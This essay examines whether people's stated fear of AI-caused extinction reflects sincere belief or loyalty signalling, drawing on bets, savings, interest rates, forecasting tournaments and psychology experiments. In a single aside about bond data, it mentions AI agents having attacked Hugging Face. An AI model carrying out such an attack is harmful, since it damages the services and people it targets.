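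Seeing whether people act on their concern in private is a better test than seeing whether they act on it when it's expensive, because sincere people also do less of something when it costs more. If Ben gives $5,000 a year to an AI safety charity when his friends can see the gift and $200 when they can't, he probably cares a lot about what his friends think. If his giving fell by the same amount after he lost a well-paid job, we would learn almost nothing about his motive.

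### An argument on LessWrong in 2026

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, since everyone alive today will otherwise die. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years if it goes well. Launching it immediately raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. The model counts only people who already exist. In the discussion under the paper, Bostrom said he would not argue that this was the correct moral stance.

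One critic compared the model to advice for someone who doesn't mind killing other people to stay alive. The critic thought existing people care about the future of humanity, so an analysis of what is good for them shouldn't ignore it. Barnett replied that most people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends. The critic answered that people's concern for humanity's future isn't coherent but is "really quite strong".

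Barnett asked how anyone could test that, and said that almost every measure he could think of seemed to falsify it. He cited research on how people save and discount the future. He also pointed out that people are having fewer children, that political debate is nearly all about people alive today, and that voters have consistently put cheap fossil fuels ahead of their concern about the climate.

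Saving rates and birth rates are poor tests of whether people care about existential risk. Someone who saves nothing for retirement still cares whether she goes hungry at 80. A couple who stop at one child aren't choosing extinction, because humanity's survival doesn't depend on their having a second.

Politics is a better test, since governments can do something about the distant future. The critic noted that governments plan decades ahead when they set climate rules, and design nuclear waste policies to work for hundreds of years. Bostrom replied that governments spend much less on these things than on amenities for people alive now, and often leave future generations with large debts. The critic agreed that people care less about future generations, but said this is very different from not minding if humanity dies out. If everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died, practically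 any politician would call it a catastrophe.

Barnett was talking about the general public. If he is right, people who care deeply about the distant future are unusual, and we have more reason to ask where their concern came from, though it can still be sincere.

### What people say about extinction

Barnett also cited *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, in which Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) surveyed British and American adults and Oxford students about how bad human extinction would be. They report 2,507 participants in total, although the samples they describe add up to 2,485.

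In the first study, 78 per cent of 183 Americans said extinction would be bad. Asked how strongly they felt that it needs to be prevented, they averaged 6.0 on a seven-point scale. They also thought funding prevention was more important than funding areas such as education and health care (an average of 5.4, where 4 was the midpoint).

The other studies used a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everybody. Those who ranked them in that order then said which step was worse, from nobody to 80 per cent or from 80 per cent to everybody. Anna would choose the first step, because it kills 6.4 billion of 8 billion people, while the second kills another 1.6 billion. Ben would choose the second, because it also prevents all future generations from being born.

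Schubert and colleagues say that people who choose the second step find extinction "uniquely bad". They gave some participants other versions of the question:

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People committed to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain version | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| The victims become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – | – |
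| Reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Survivors' descendants live in a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Among the public and the students, every difference from the plain version was statistically significant except the one for sterility in the American sample. In both public samples, people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad.

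Barnett correctly quoted the result for the plain version. But a short reminder roughly doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad, and Schubert and colleagues warn that answers to the plain version may not be people's considered views. The survey therefore gives the critic some support too. "Strong but incoherent" is a fair description of many people's concern, because they want to spend more on preventing extinction than on hospitals, yet forget about future generations unless someone mentions them.

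Schubert and colleagues recruited the 71 people in the table's last column through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups about existential risk. All named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The researchers thought a high figure in this group would link people's answers to their real-world behaviour. But they chose these people mainly for their stated priorities, not for anything they had done. Many had probably also come across Parfit's thought experiment before and knew which answer their friends would give.

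### Saving for retirement

People who expect doom are sometimes asked why they're saving for retirement. How good a question this is depends on how likely they think doom is. Suppose a 35-year-old thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that everyone will die before she turns 65. Each dollar in her pension then has a 70 per cent chance of being useful to her. An annual fee of 1.2 per cent would reduce the value of her savings by about as much over 30 years, since 0.988^30 is roughly 0.7. This is a reason to save a little less, but many people save despite fees like that.

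Anna's estimate of a 10 per cent chance of extinction this century, spread evenly over the remaining years, lowers the expected value of her savings as much as an annual fee of about 0.14 per cent would. That is too small an effect to detect in her bank statements. A 90 per cent chance within ten years is equivalent to a fee of about 21 per cent a year, so somebody who claims to believe that but locks money away for 30 years needs to explain why.

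Nobody seems to have compared the savings of people who fear extinction with those of similar people who don't. The available evidence is a handful of forum posts, and they disagree. *Rational retirement plans* lists the ways the future might go, without settling how likely each is, and gives "a sense of normalcy" as the main reason for continuing to save. One forum member was still saving but had begun to spend more freely, throw more parties and donate only to reducing existential risk. Another pointed out that some American retirement accounts let savers withdraw what they have paid in at any time, so using one doesn't require much confidence in survival.

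In the discussion of *How much money should we be saving for retirement*, one person thought saving made sense only for those who would retire within five or ten years. Another said that investments in AI companies could return a thousand times their value if very advanced AI arrives soon, which would be a reason to save more than usual. In the economic model in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), people who expect AI systems to replace human workers also have a reason to build up wealth beforehand if wealthier households will control more of those systems.

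People can also stop saving because they are optimistic about AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*, reports Musk's view that saving won't matter because AI will create abundance. An investigator who found an empty pension account therefore couldn't tell whether its owner expected extinction or abundance.

The forum members described their savings where other members could read it, so even this evidence isn't fully private. But anyone who wanted to look as committed as possible would have had little reason to admit to still paying into a pension.

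### Betting on the end of the world

People can bet on extinction if the person who expects survival pays first, since nobody could collect winnings afterward. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in a bet on whether AI that isn't aligned with human values will end the world by 1 January 2030. Under the terms published in Caplan (2017), if there are still biological humans on the Earth's surface that day, Caplan wins and Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation.

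At a real interest rate of 2 per cent, $200 in 13 years' time is worth about $155 today. If Yudkowsky thinks the probability of doom is *p*, he receives $100 now and expects to pay back (1 − *p*) × $155. He breaks even when:

*p* = 1 − 100/155 ≈ 35%

If he thought doom had a 50 per cent chance, he would expect to repay about $77 and gain $23. At 10 per cent, he would expect to repay $139 and lose $39.

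Yudkowsky wrote under Caplan's post that their bet didn't necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance", so it doesn't show that he put the chance of doom above 35 per cent. He had just lost two bets worth thousands of dollars, while Caplan had never lost one, so he jokingly proposed to exploit Caplan's luck by having him bet on the world's survival.

The economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan. Caplan noted that repaying $200 for $100 after 13 years amounts to a real interest rate of about 5.5 per cent. If a bank would have lent Yudkowsky the $100 at 2 per cent, he would have had the same money to spend and owed only $129 in 2030, so the bank loan would have been better for him however likely doom was. If he could only have borrowed at 8 per cent, he should have taken Caplan's money even if he was sure the world would survive. Whether someone takes the bet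 could therefore depend more on the interest rate they can get elsewhere than on their beliefs.

The bet was public, and Yudkowsky stood to lose very little. One commenter joked about people who signal their sincerity on the most important questions of the day by betting trivial sums.

Greg Colbourn has bet a larger amount. In 2024, another effective altruist gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to stop the development of more powerful AI, and Colbourn promised to pay €20,000 plus inflation if he or his heirs were alive at the end of 2027. He thought there was about a 50% chance he would never have to pay, so he expected roughly to break even. He also thought €10,000 would do far more good for the campaign in 2024 than €20,000 at the end of 2027.

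Critics told Colbourn that he could have borrowed the money more cheaply. He replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no steady income, and that his main motive was to signal how seriously he took the danger. He would have preferred to bet against somebody who dismissed it completely, because a bet with another effective altruist wouldn't impress outsiders as much.

Colbourn's bet is one of the few cases in which a worried person has openly said he was sending a signal. But he wanted to signal his conviction, mostly to people outside his community, which fits poorly with the idea that he was trying to prove his loyalty to it. He could also be entirely sincere, since someone who expects a catastrophe has good reason to convince others that he expects it.

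Colbourn has since made a smaller bet with Caplan, described in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026). Colbourn received $250 and will owe $500 plus inflation if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030. With less than four years to go and a 2 per cent interest rate, he breaks even if the chance of the world ending by then is about 46 per cent. Caplan says that nobody else had tried to make this bet with him since 2017, and that he has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years. He thinks they would do so if they took their own view seriously.

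Someone who is certain of doom might borrow heavily and spend the money on enjoying herself. But if she thinks doom is only 30 per cent likely, borrowing that much gives her a 70 per cent chance of surviving and going bankrupt. She may also have better uses for the money. *You can't really bet on doom* argues that people who see some hope of stopping AI should put a lot of their time and money into trying. It also points out that accepting $100 now as a bet on doom isn't a great signal, because people who are bad at saving would find the offer attractive anyway.

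Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, but bets on other questions avoid this problem. In 2026 MacAskill staked $10,000 against $40,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll that economic growth will become very fast. At those odds, the bet is worth making only if MacAskill thinks the chance is above 20 per cent, and he will probably be able to use the money if he wins. A bet like this is better evidence of what somebody expects from AI, though not of whether they fear extinction.

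### Careers, resignations and equity

Career changes involve far more money than any of these bets, but a person's colleagues nearly always know about them. The same is true of a resignation followed by a public warning, like Coxon's. These acts are strong evidence that the person cares about something, but that could include their reputation.

Kokotajlo's is the best-known case of someone risking equity. By his own account, when he left OpenAI in 2024 he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though he expected to lose shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares of former employees who hadn't signed. His decision is no less impressive for that, because he made it expecting to lose his shares.

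Kokotajlo could have left, signed the agreement, kept the shares and quietly given some of the money to AI safety. He evidently cared a lot about being free to speak. Someone who believed the public needed a warning would refuse to sign, and so might someone who wanted a reputation for courage. But that would have been a lot of money to give up for a reputation, and friends in AI safety would probably have respected him for simply leaving.

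Sacrifices that people keep quiet about would be better evidence of sincere concern than public ones. An engineer might turn down a job at an AI company because she is afraid of what it is building, but tell her friends that she didn't like the commute. Outsiders rarely learn about such cases, so the sacrifices people can cite are mostly public, and a list of them can make worried people look more interested in an audience than they are.

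Some people also judge sincerity by mood. One writer complained that many machine learning researchers say there is a 5, 15 or even 40 per cent chance that AI will destroy civilisation, but don't seem upset or do anything about it. He contrasted them with Musk, who had looked sad and fatalistic when a podcaster asked him about the subject. But a podcast is very public, so Musk's mood there may not show how he feels in private. In a forum discussion, someone else pointed out that when a group's leaders seem anxious, its members may show their devotion by being anxious too. A researcher who seems calm may be insincere or may just have a calm temperament.

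### What interest rates can tell us

Bond markets provide a much larger test. Investors trade to make money, and few get social credit for buying or selling a government bond. If many investors expected the world to end, they would have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates.

In a standard economic model, the real interest rate is roughly:

*r* = *ρ* + *γg* + *h*

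Here *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer, and *h* is the annual chance of extinction. If *ρ* is 1 per cent, *γ* is 1 and *g* is 1.5 per cent, the interest rate without any risk of extinction is 2.5 per cent. A 30 per cent chance of extinction over 30 years, which worked like a pension fee of 1.2 per cent, raises it to 3.7 per cent.

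Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, point out that fast growth would also raise interest rates, because people who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now. So if investors expected AI to transform the world soon, long-term rates should be high whether they thought it would make everyone rich or kill everyone. In an earlier forum post, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low, and concluded that either such AI is probably decades away or markets are badly underestimating how soon it will come.

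Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the prediction is less clear because "economic growth" can take different forms. People may not bother to save more if growth mainly means more of what they already buy, but they might save as much as they can if it means being able to buy 20 more years of healthy life in 2045.

Another critic doubted that people who expect doom go on spending sprees. He compared them to card players with a bad hand, who do best to assume that the card they need will turn up, because nothing they do matters if it doesn't. A worried person might likewise plan for the futures in which humanity survives, and keep saving.

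*Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bond yields around 15 major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and were still lower 15 trading days later. In a simplified version of the paper's model, the average release either reduced investors' estimate of the annual chance of "doom" or "bliss" by about 0.13 percentage points, made them expect slower growth, or did some of both.

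Andrews and Farboodi use "bliss" to mean growth so fast that nothing is scarce any more. Bond prices can't show whether investors expect bliss or doom, because a bond is worthless to its owner in either case. The fall in yields suggests that investors took AI seriously, but not that they were afraid of it. If anything, the releases may have made them *less* worried about extinction. The data also stop at the end of 2024, well before AI agents attacked Hugging Face.

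Bond prices are a poor test of the signalling hypothesis, mainly because they reflect the beliefs of everyone who owns bonds. A few thousand effective altruists and rationalists could sell every bond they own without moving the price much. Low interest rates are some evidence that investors in general don't expect doom soon, but they don't show whether the people who talk about doom are sincere.

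### Why sincere people may do very little

Private conduct can make people look less concerned than they are. A smoker may sincerely believe that cigarettes will kill him and still keep smoking. Similarly, someone who fears extinction can intend for years to change jobs and never do so.

Individuals also have very little influence over whether humanity survives. In the earlier example, $1 billion reduced the chance of extinction from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent. If the effect is proportional to the size of the gift, $10,000 reduces it by one in 100 million. For a donor who cares only about her own life, and values it at $10 million, that reduction is worth 10 cents, so she could rationally give nothing even if she were terrified.

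An altruist would count everyone the same $10,000 saves, which in expectation is 80 of the 8 billion people alive today. She may believe the risk is real and still not give, because she doesn't care enough about strangers. Few people give most of their money to malaria charities either, and we don't take that as evidence that they doubt malaria kills people.

People's conduct is also easy to misread. On LessWrong, somebody argued that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wasn't worried about AI because he had no children and was having a bunker built. Barnett answered that if AI caused human extinction, Altman would die with everyone else, and that even if he survived in a bunker, he would lose most of the people and things he valued. Someone else could have cited the same bunker as proof that Altman was worried.

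Someone can believe in a risk without caring much about its victims, which defends Anna against the charge of insincerity better than it defends Ben. Anna says only that extinction is fairly likely, and her inaction doesn't contradict that. Ben says that extinction would be a moral disaster and that preventing it matters more than almost anything else. If he could easily afford to give and knows of a charity he trusts, but gives only when his friends will hear about it, weakness of will is a poor excuse for not giving at other times, because it doesn't stop him when they will know.

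## How experiments could separate loyalty from sincere belief

If Ben gives to AI safety only when his friends will hear about it, they may be the reason, or those may also be the occasions when somebody has just explained what the charity does. An experimenter can rule out the second explanation by randomly choosing who gets an audience and keeping everything else the same. Psychologists and economists have developed several experiments like this, mostly to study American politics.

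### Loyalty or distrust

Imagine that two people each see a 20 per cent chance that a new AI model is dangerous, and then the company that built it announces that it is safe. Both believe the company would say this 90 per cent of the time if the model were safe. One believes the company would also say it 30 per cent of the time if the model were dangerous, so her estimate should fall to about 8 per cent. The other thinks that figure is 85 per cent, so his estimate should only fall to about 19 per cent.

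Someone who dismisses reassuring evidence from an AI company may be doing so out of loyalty to his worried friends, or he may just distrust the company. Economists call this an identification problem, because loyalty and reasonable distrust produce the same behaviour and an observer can't infer the cause from the behaviour alone. The two can also be hard to separate within one person. He may distrust AI companies because his friends do, or because he has watched the companies break promises.

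The best-known experiment on identity and evidence has a similar problem. In 2017, Dan Kahan and colleagues reported showing 1,111 American adults a table of invented results. In one version, 223 patients who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 who didn't use it got better and 21 got worse. That means 75 per cent of the users improved, against 84 per cent of the others, but many people conclude that the cream works because 223 is the biggest number. In another version, similar figures described crime in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns.

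People who were good with numbers did better on the skin-cream problem. On the gun-control problem, they did better mainly when the right answer suited their politics, so the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed the most. Kahan and colleagues proposed that people with strong reasoning skills use them selectively to protect beliefs they value, which they called motivated numeracy. If people reasoned this way about existential risk, a sophisticated argument for worrying would be no sign that its author had followed the evidence.

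Other researchers have had trouble finding the effect. Two cognitive scientists, Ballarini and Sloman, said they had failed to replicate it, though Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), hosted a critique of how convincing their replication was. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson and colleagues, 2021) found no clear support for the claim that the most numerate people are the most biased. So there is little reason to assume that clever people who fear extinction are unusually good at fooling themselves.

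Even a successful replication would leave the cause in doubt. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that the standard designs often can't show that political identity biases people. Kahan and colleagues could randomly assign which table people saw, but not whether they were conservative. Conservatives and liberals also start with different beliefs about guns. Someone confident that a ban raises crime will recheck a table that seems to show the opposite, just as most people would weigh themselves again if a scale said they had lost 20 kilos overnight. The notes to an interview with Tappin, *How does your identity influence what you believe*, call this explanation "plain old boring prior beliefs".

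The same criticism applies to comparisons of effective altruists with outsiders, because the two groups differ in what they have read as well as in who their friends are. If researchers showed both groups a sceptical paper about AI risk and the effective altruists thought less of it than the outsiders did, we would learn almost nothing about loyalty.

### Asking people whether the news is true

The economist Michael Thaler found a way to remove prior beliefs from the comparison. In the experiment in *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler 2020), about 1,000 Americans answered factual questions on subjects such as crime and refugees, each time giving a number that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then got a message saying that the true answer was above or below their number, and had to guess whether the message came from True News, which was always right, or Fake News,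 which was always wrong.

A person who reasons correctly can't learn anything about the source from this message. She has just said that "above" and "below" are equally likely to be true, so True News was as likely to send one as the other, and so was Fake News. If she still trusts one message more, her prior belief about the subject can't explain it. Thaler describes what she does with an equation:

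log-odds of True News after the message = log-odds before + *φm*

Here *m* is how much more she wants the message to be true than false, and *φ* is how much she lets that preference affect her. For someone who follows the evidence, *φ* is zero.

On the nine political topics, people thought that messages favouring their own party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News. The effect was statistically clear on eight of the nine, was larger among strong partisans, and appeared again in a preregistered replication a year later. Suppose people gave welcome news a 54.5 per cent chance of coming from True News and unwelcome news a 45.5 per cent chance. Wanting an answer to be true then had the same effect as evidence that raised the odds of that answer by a factor of 1.2. This bias is small, but it could add up over hundreds of articles.

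Thaler's result shows that people favour some conclusions, not that they do so to impress anybody. In his model the bias is a plain mistake with no further purpose. A study of loyalty would therefore have to vary the audience as well. Researchers could ask effective altruists to guess the average extinction estimate in AI Impacts' latest survey, and then tell them that the true figure is higher or lower than they guessed. Most people would presumably prefer it to be lower, since they don't want to die. If members found "higher" more believable, and especially if the difference grew when their friends could see their answers, loyalty would be a plausible explanation. (So would the wish to hear that one had chosen the right career.)

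### Paying for accuracy

People who give a false answer to support their side may give a true one if they are paid to be correct. In 2015, John Bullock and colleagues published experiments in which they paid Americans small sums for correct answers to factual questions about politics. The payments shrank the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by more than half, and by about 80 per cent when people could also earn something by admitting that they didn't know. Markus Prior and colleagues found in the same year that payments roughly halved partisan bias in answers about the economy. In both studies, much of the disagreement apparently came from party loyalty rather than sincere belief.

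Researchers can't pay anyone for correctly predicting extinction, because nobody would be left to collect. They can pay for forecasts of earlier events, such as how well AI systems will do on a test next year. Or they can use reciprocal scoring, which pays people for correctly guessing what other forecasters will say. But reciprocal scoring can reward people for hiding their own beliefs. A participant who thinks the risk is 20 per cent, and knows that the others will say 1 per cent, earns the most by writing 1 per cent.

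Payments are also better at exposing insincere talk than at showing that loyalty has shaped a sincere belief. If Clara thinks the chance of extinction is 2 per cent but says 20 to please her friends, money may persuade her to say 2. If a year of her friends' approval has made her believe 20, she will bet on 20 and lose her money. An experiment in which payments had no effect would therefore not rule out Funkhouser's version of the signalling hypothesis, in which beliefs themselves are signals.

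### When nobody is watching

The simplest test of signalling is to compare what people say in public with what they say in private. This test is not decisive, because people still care about their reputation when they are alone.

Jordan and Rand doubt that anonymity stops people from signaling. *Signaling when no one is watching* reports anonymous experiments in which 8,440 people read about somebody behaving selfishly and said how outraged they were. Some of them could also share money with a third person, which is a good way to look trustworthy. Those who couldn't share reported more outrage, even though they had no audience. That would make sense in front of an audience, since someone who can't show her virtue by sharing has more use for condemning other people.

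Jordan and Rand think that people follow a rule of thumb that their reputation is usually at stake, and keep following it when it isn't. If they are right, a member who has learned to take extinction seriously among friends may go on doing so in an anonymous survey, so finding that privacy makes no difference wouldn't refute the signalling hypothesis. Experimenters could get around this problem by adapting Jordan and Rand's own design. They could let half the members show their loyalty in some other way first, perhaps by volunteering to run the group's next event, and then ask everyone anonymously about extinction. If the signalling hypothesis is right, the members who had already shown their loyalty should sound less worried, because they would have less need to show it again.

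Responding to evidence doesn't rule out signalling either. *Punitive but Discerning* reports eight studies with 15,472 Americans on whether the desire to look virtuous makes people punish wrongdoers. This desire can lead people to punish even when it isn't clear that anyone deserves it, but it doesn't make them less sensitive to the details of the case. By analogy, someone could exaggerate her fear of extinction to please her friends and still lower her estimate of the risk after good news.

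### Changing the messenger

An experimenter can separate loyalty from distrust by keeping the argument fixed and changing who delivers it. Recent research on conspiracy theories does this. In earlier experiments, people who believed a conspiracy theory talked with an AI system that answered their own reasons with evidence, and their belief fell substantially and for a long time. They might have listened only because a chatbot has no obvious political side. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* tested this possibility and found that the conversations also worked when people thought they were talking to a human.

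The believers seemed immune to evidence, perhaps because nobody had offered them any that addressed their reasons. Tone also matters. In an experiment described in New Instruments' *The Fairest Test*, mild counterarguments made people less certain of their deeply held views, while vitriolic ones made those views more extreme. So if people in AI safety refuse to reconsider when a critic calls it a cult, this is poor evidence that they would refuse when given a polite and relevant objection.

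A fair test would give worried members the same polite argument against AI risk, sometimes from another member and sometimes from an outsider with equal expertise. If they accepted it only from the member, they would be responding to the speaker's membership. They might still have a decent reason, because a fellow member has probably read the arguments they find convincing. Experimenters could reduce this problem by using an argument that participants can check themselves, such as one that points out an error in a calculation.

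Researchers could also test whether a person's estimate depends on the argument she gives for it. *Why They Disagree*, a study of debates about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, divides each side's case into definitions, facts, causes and moral premises. Researchers could break down a single believer's case in a similar way. Suppose she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of human-level AI this century, a 50 per cent chance that it would want to kill everyone, and a 50 per cent chance that it would then succeed. Her estimate of extinction should be 20 per cent. If someone convinces her that the last figure is only 25 per cent, her estimate should fall to 10 per cent. If it stays at 20 and she can't name another way that AI might kill everyone, then something other than this argument must be supporting it, possibly loyalty or stubbornness.

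### A tournament about extinction

The research that comes closest to testing people who worry about existential risk wasn't designed to study loyalty. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to estimate the chances of various catastrophes. Some were experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting near-term events. About 42 per cent of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

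According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, participants could earn money by persuading others, correctly predicting nearer-term events and guessing each other's forecasts. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4 per cent, and the median expert at 3 per cent. "Extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people left.

In the tournament described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), four months of discussion hardly moved either side. The researchers find this puzzling if the participants were carefully weighing the evidence, but less so if people look for support for their existing views when events are unlikely to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future, but not for the near future.

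Either signalling or sincere belief could produce that pattern. An alarming forecast for 2100 can't embarrass the forecaster in their lifetime, but someone who sincerely expects dangerous AI in the 2040s also has no reason to forecast anything unusual for 2024. The same participants overestimated how worried the *others* were about AI in the long run. The tournament paid people for guessing this correctly, so the overestimate was probably an honest mistake, perhaps because most people they knew were worried.

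One participant gave a more mundane reason for the lack of movement. Astral Codex Ten quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, as saying that the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions. Many of the sceptics suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. One person thought that AI could never understand causes, and McCluskey made some headway by pointing them to research on the subject.

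The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts with outcomes for the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be resolved. Both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent. Across this and three other measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7 per cent, and the experts 24.6 per cent.

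But the experts did worse on green technology, and overall the two groups were about equally accurate. Accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with how likely people thought an existential catastrophe was. If loyalty made worried people bad at forecasting in general, their short-term record should have been worse than other people's, and it wasn't. Loyalty could still distort their long-term estimates, which nobody can check yet.

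After reading the results, the blogger behind Astral Codex Ten lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 33 per cent to 20 to 25 per cent, which he said was as low as he could make it go. He told his many rationalist readers that he had become less worried. A person who wanted to look loyal had little reason to do that, although a modest revision also lets a writer look open-minded without leaving the worried camp.

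### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the same institute tried again with a smaller group. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff and other effective altruists had suggested the worried participants.

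| | Worried group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Median chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Median date when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The worried group moved much further in percentage points, but odds give a fairer comparison when one side starts near zero. The worried group's odds fell by a quarter and the sceptics' rose by a fifth, so the two groups moved by broadly similar amounts. They still ended up about 200 times apart, and many participants said that something other than the project's arguments had changed their minds.

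Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Both thought that very powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they wanted to see AI systems do something dangerous before accepting a theory that predicted it. The worried group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, as it was for most large mammals when humans came. This evidence suggests that people can disagree enormously about extinction because they start from different assumptions about history.

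Both the sceptics and the people who fear extinction said they would learn a lot if their peers changed their minds about AI risk over time. Conformity or a wish to stay on good terms with friends would explain this answer, but it is also what a sensible person would say if she thought her peers were well informed. Since both groups gave it, it isn't peculiar to people who fear extinction.

In the discussion of the project, one commenter argued that AI safety researchers had more to lose than superforecasters. If the researchers are right, they may be among the most important people in history, while a superforecaster could raise his estimate to 2 or 3 per cent without much regret. This is a reason to suspect bias, but the motive is self-importance, which a person can enjoy without belonging to any group. Another commenter thought that worried people rely on long theoretical arguments because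 what they are predicting has no precedent.

People who argue for eight weeks and hardly change their minds may have reasons other than loyalty, since scholars who collaborate with their opponents don't change their minds much either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that when such scholars were asked whether anyone had changed their mind, about 34 per cent said somebody had, 24 per cent said no and 41 per cent gave a more complicated answer. Those scholars were mostly arguing about theories in their own fields, where human survival was not at stake.

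Newcomers seem easier to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the anonymous answers that 89 people gave before and after the talk at Harvard. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

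The newcomers probably had few friends in the AI safety community to impress, and nobody could trace their answers, so the talk itself is the most likely cause of the change. They may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, Nate Soares, who is one of the study's two authors and runs the institute where Yudkowsky works. The study also had no comparison group that heard a different talk. A good follow-up study would let some newcomers join a local group and others only read about the arguments, then ask all of them about extinction a year later.

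### What each explanation predicts

Nobody seems to have run an experiment that varies the audience, the payment or the messenger for people who worry about existential risk. The table shows roughly what the main explanations predict about members' estimates in such an experiment.

| Explanation | Answers become public | Audience changes | Payment for accuracy | Voicing concern costs more | Strong evidence of lower risk |
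|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty signalling | Higher in front of members, perhaps above their average | Highest for members | Lower, unless loyalty has changed the belief itself | The least loyal go quiet first | Public estimates fall little until members approve |
| Sincere belief | No change | No change | No change | People say less but believe the same | Estimates fall as far as people trust the source |
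| Conformity | Closer to members' average | Closer to each audience's average | Closer to what the person privately thinks | People go quiet once others do | Estimates fall when other people's do |
| Selection | No change | No change | No change | Some of the less worried leave | Estimates fall, and some people leave |

Most of these experiments cannot distinguish selection from sincere belief, because somebody may sincerely fear extinction and have joined the group for that reason. To measure selection, researchers would have to ask people for their estimates of the risk before they join and again a year or two later, and keep track of those who leave.

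Conformity and loyalty are easier to tell apart if everyone knows what the group thinks. The experimenters could announce that members' average estimate of the risk is 15 per cent, and ask some members for an anonymous estimate and others for one that the whole group will see. If the anonymous average is 12 per cent and the public one is 14, members are moving towards the announced average, as conformity predicts. If the public average is 19, they are going past it, which fits loyalty signalling better.

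How much should such a result change anyone's mind? A reader might begin with a 30 per cent probability that loyalty has a substantial effect on members' estimates. She thinks there would be a 40 per cent chance of finding higher estimates in public if it does, and a 20 per cent chance if it doesn't, because conformity could also raise them. The result is then twice as likely under signalling. Her odds go from 3 to 7 up to 6 to 7, and her probability rises from 30 per cent to:

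6 / (6 + 7) ≈ 46%

She should still think the signalling hypothesis is slightly more likely to be false than true. A second, independent result of the same strength would raise her probability that it is true to about 63 per cent.

Finding no difference between public and private answers would change her estimate less. Because of Jordan and Rand's work, she sees a 60 per cent chance of finding no difference even if loyalty matters, and an 80 per cent chance if it doesn't. Her probability that loyalty matters would then fall from 30 to about 24 per cent.

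It would count more heavily against the hypothesis if members reported the same high estimates after showing their loyalty in another way, when answering to outsiders who would think less of them for high estimates, and when paid for accuracy. So would finding that they quickly lower their estimates in front of their friends after reading a good argument from an outsider. If new members' estimates were also no higher than before they joined, there would seem to be little left for loyalty to explain about the estimates, though it could still explain why some members talk about extinction so much.

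An experiment comparing public and private estimates would need to ask for both in the same format. In a survey of the public connected with the 2022 tournament, asking for odds instead of percentages made estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower. An experimenter who asked for percentages in public and odds in private would find a huge difference and could mistake it for an effect of privacy. Membership is also a crude measure of loyalty. Kahan makes a similar point about politics in a post for the Cultural Cognition Project. He says that few people define themselves by an ideology, and that researchers use political outlook as a stand-in for the groups people really belong to. In a community this small, researchers could ask how many of a person's close friends are members.

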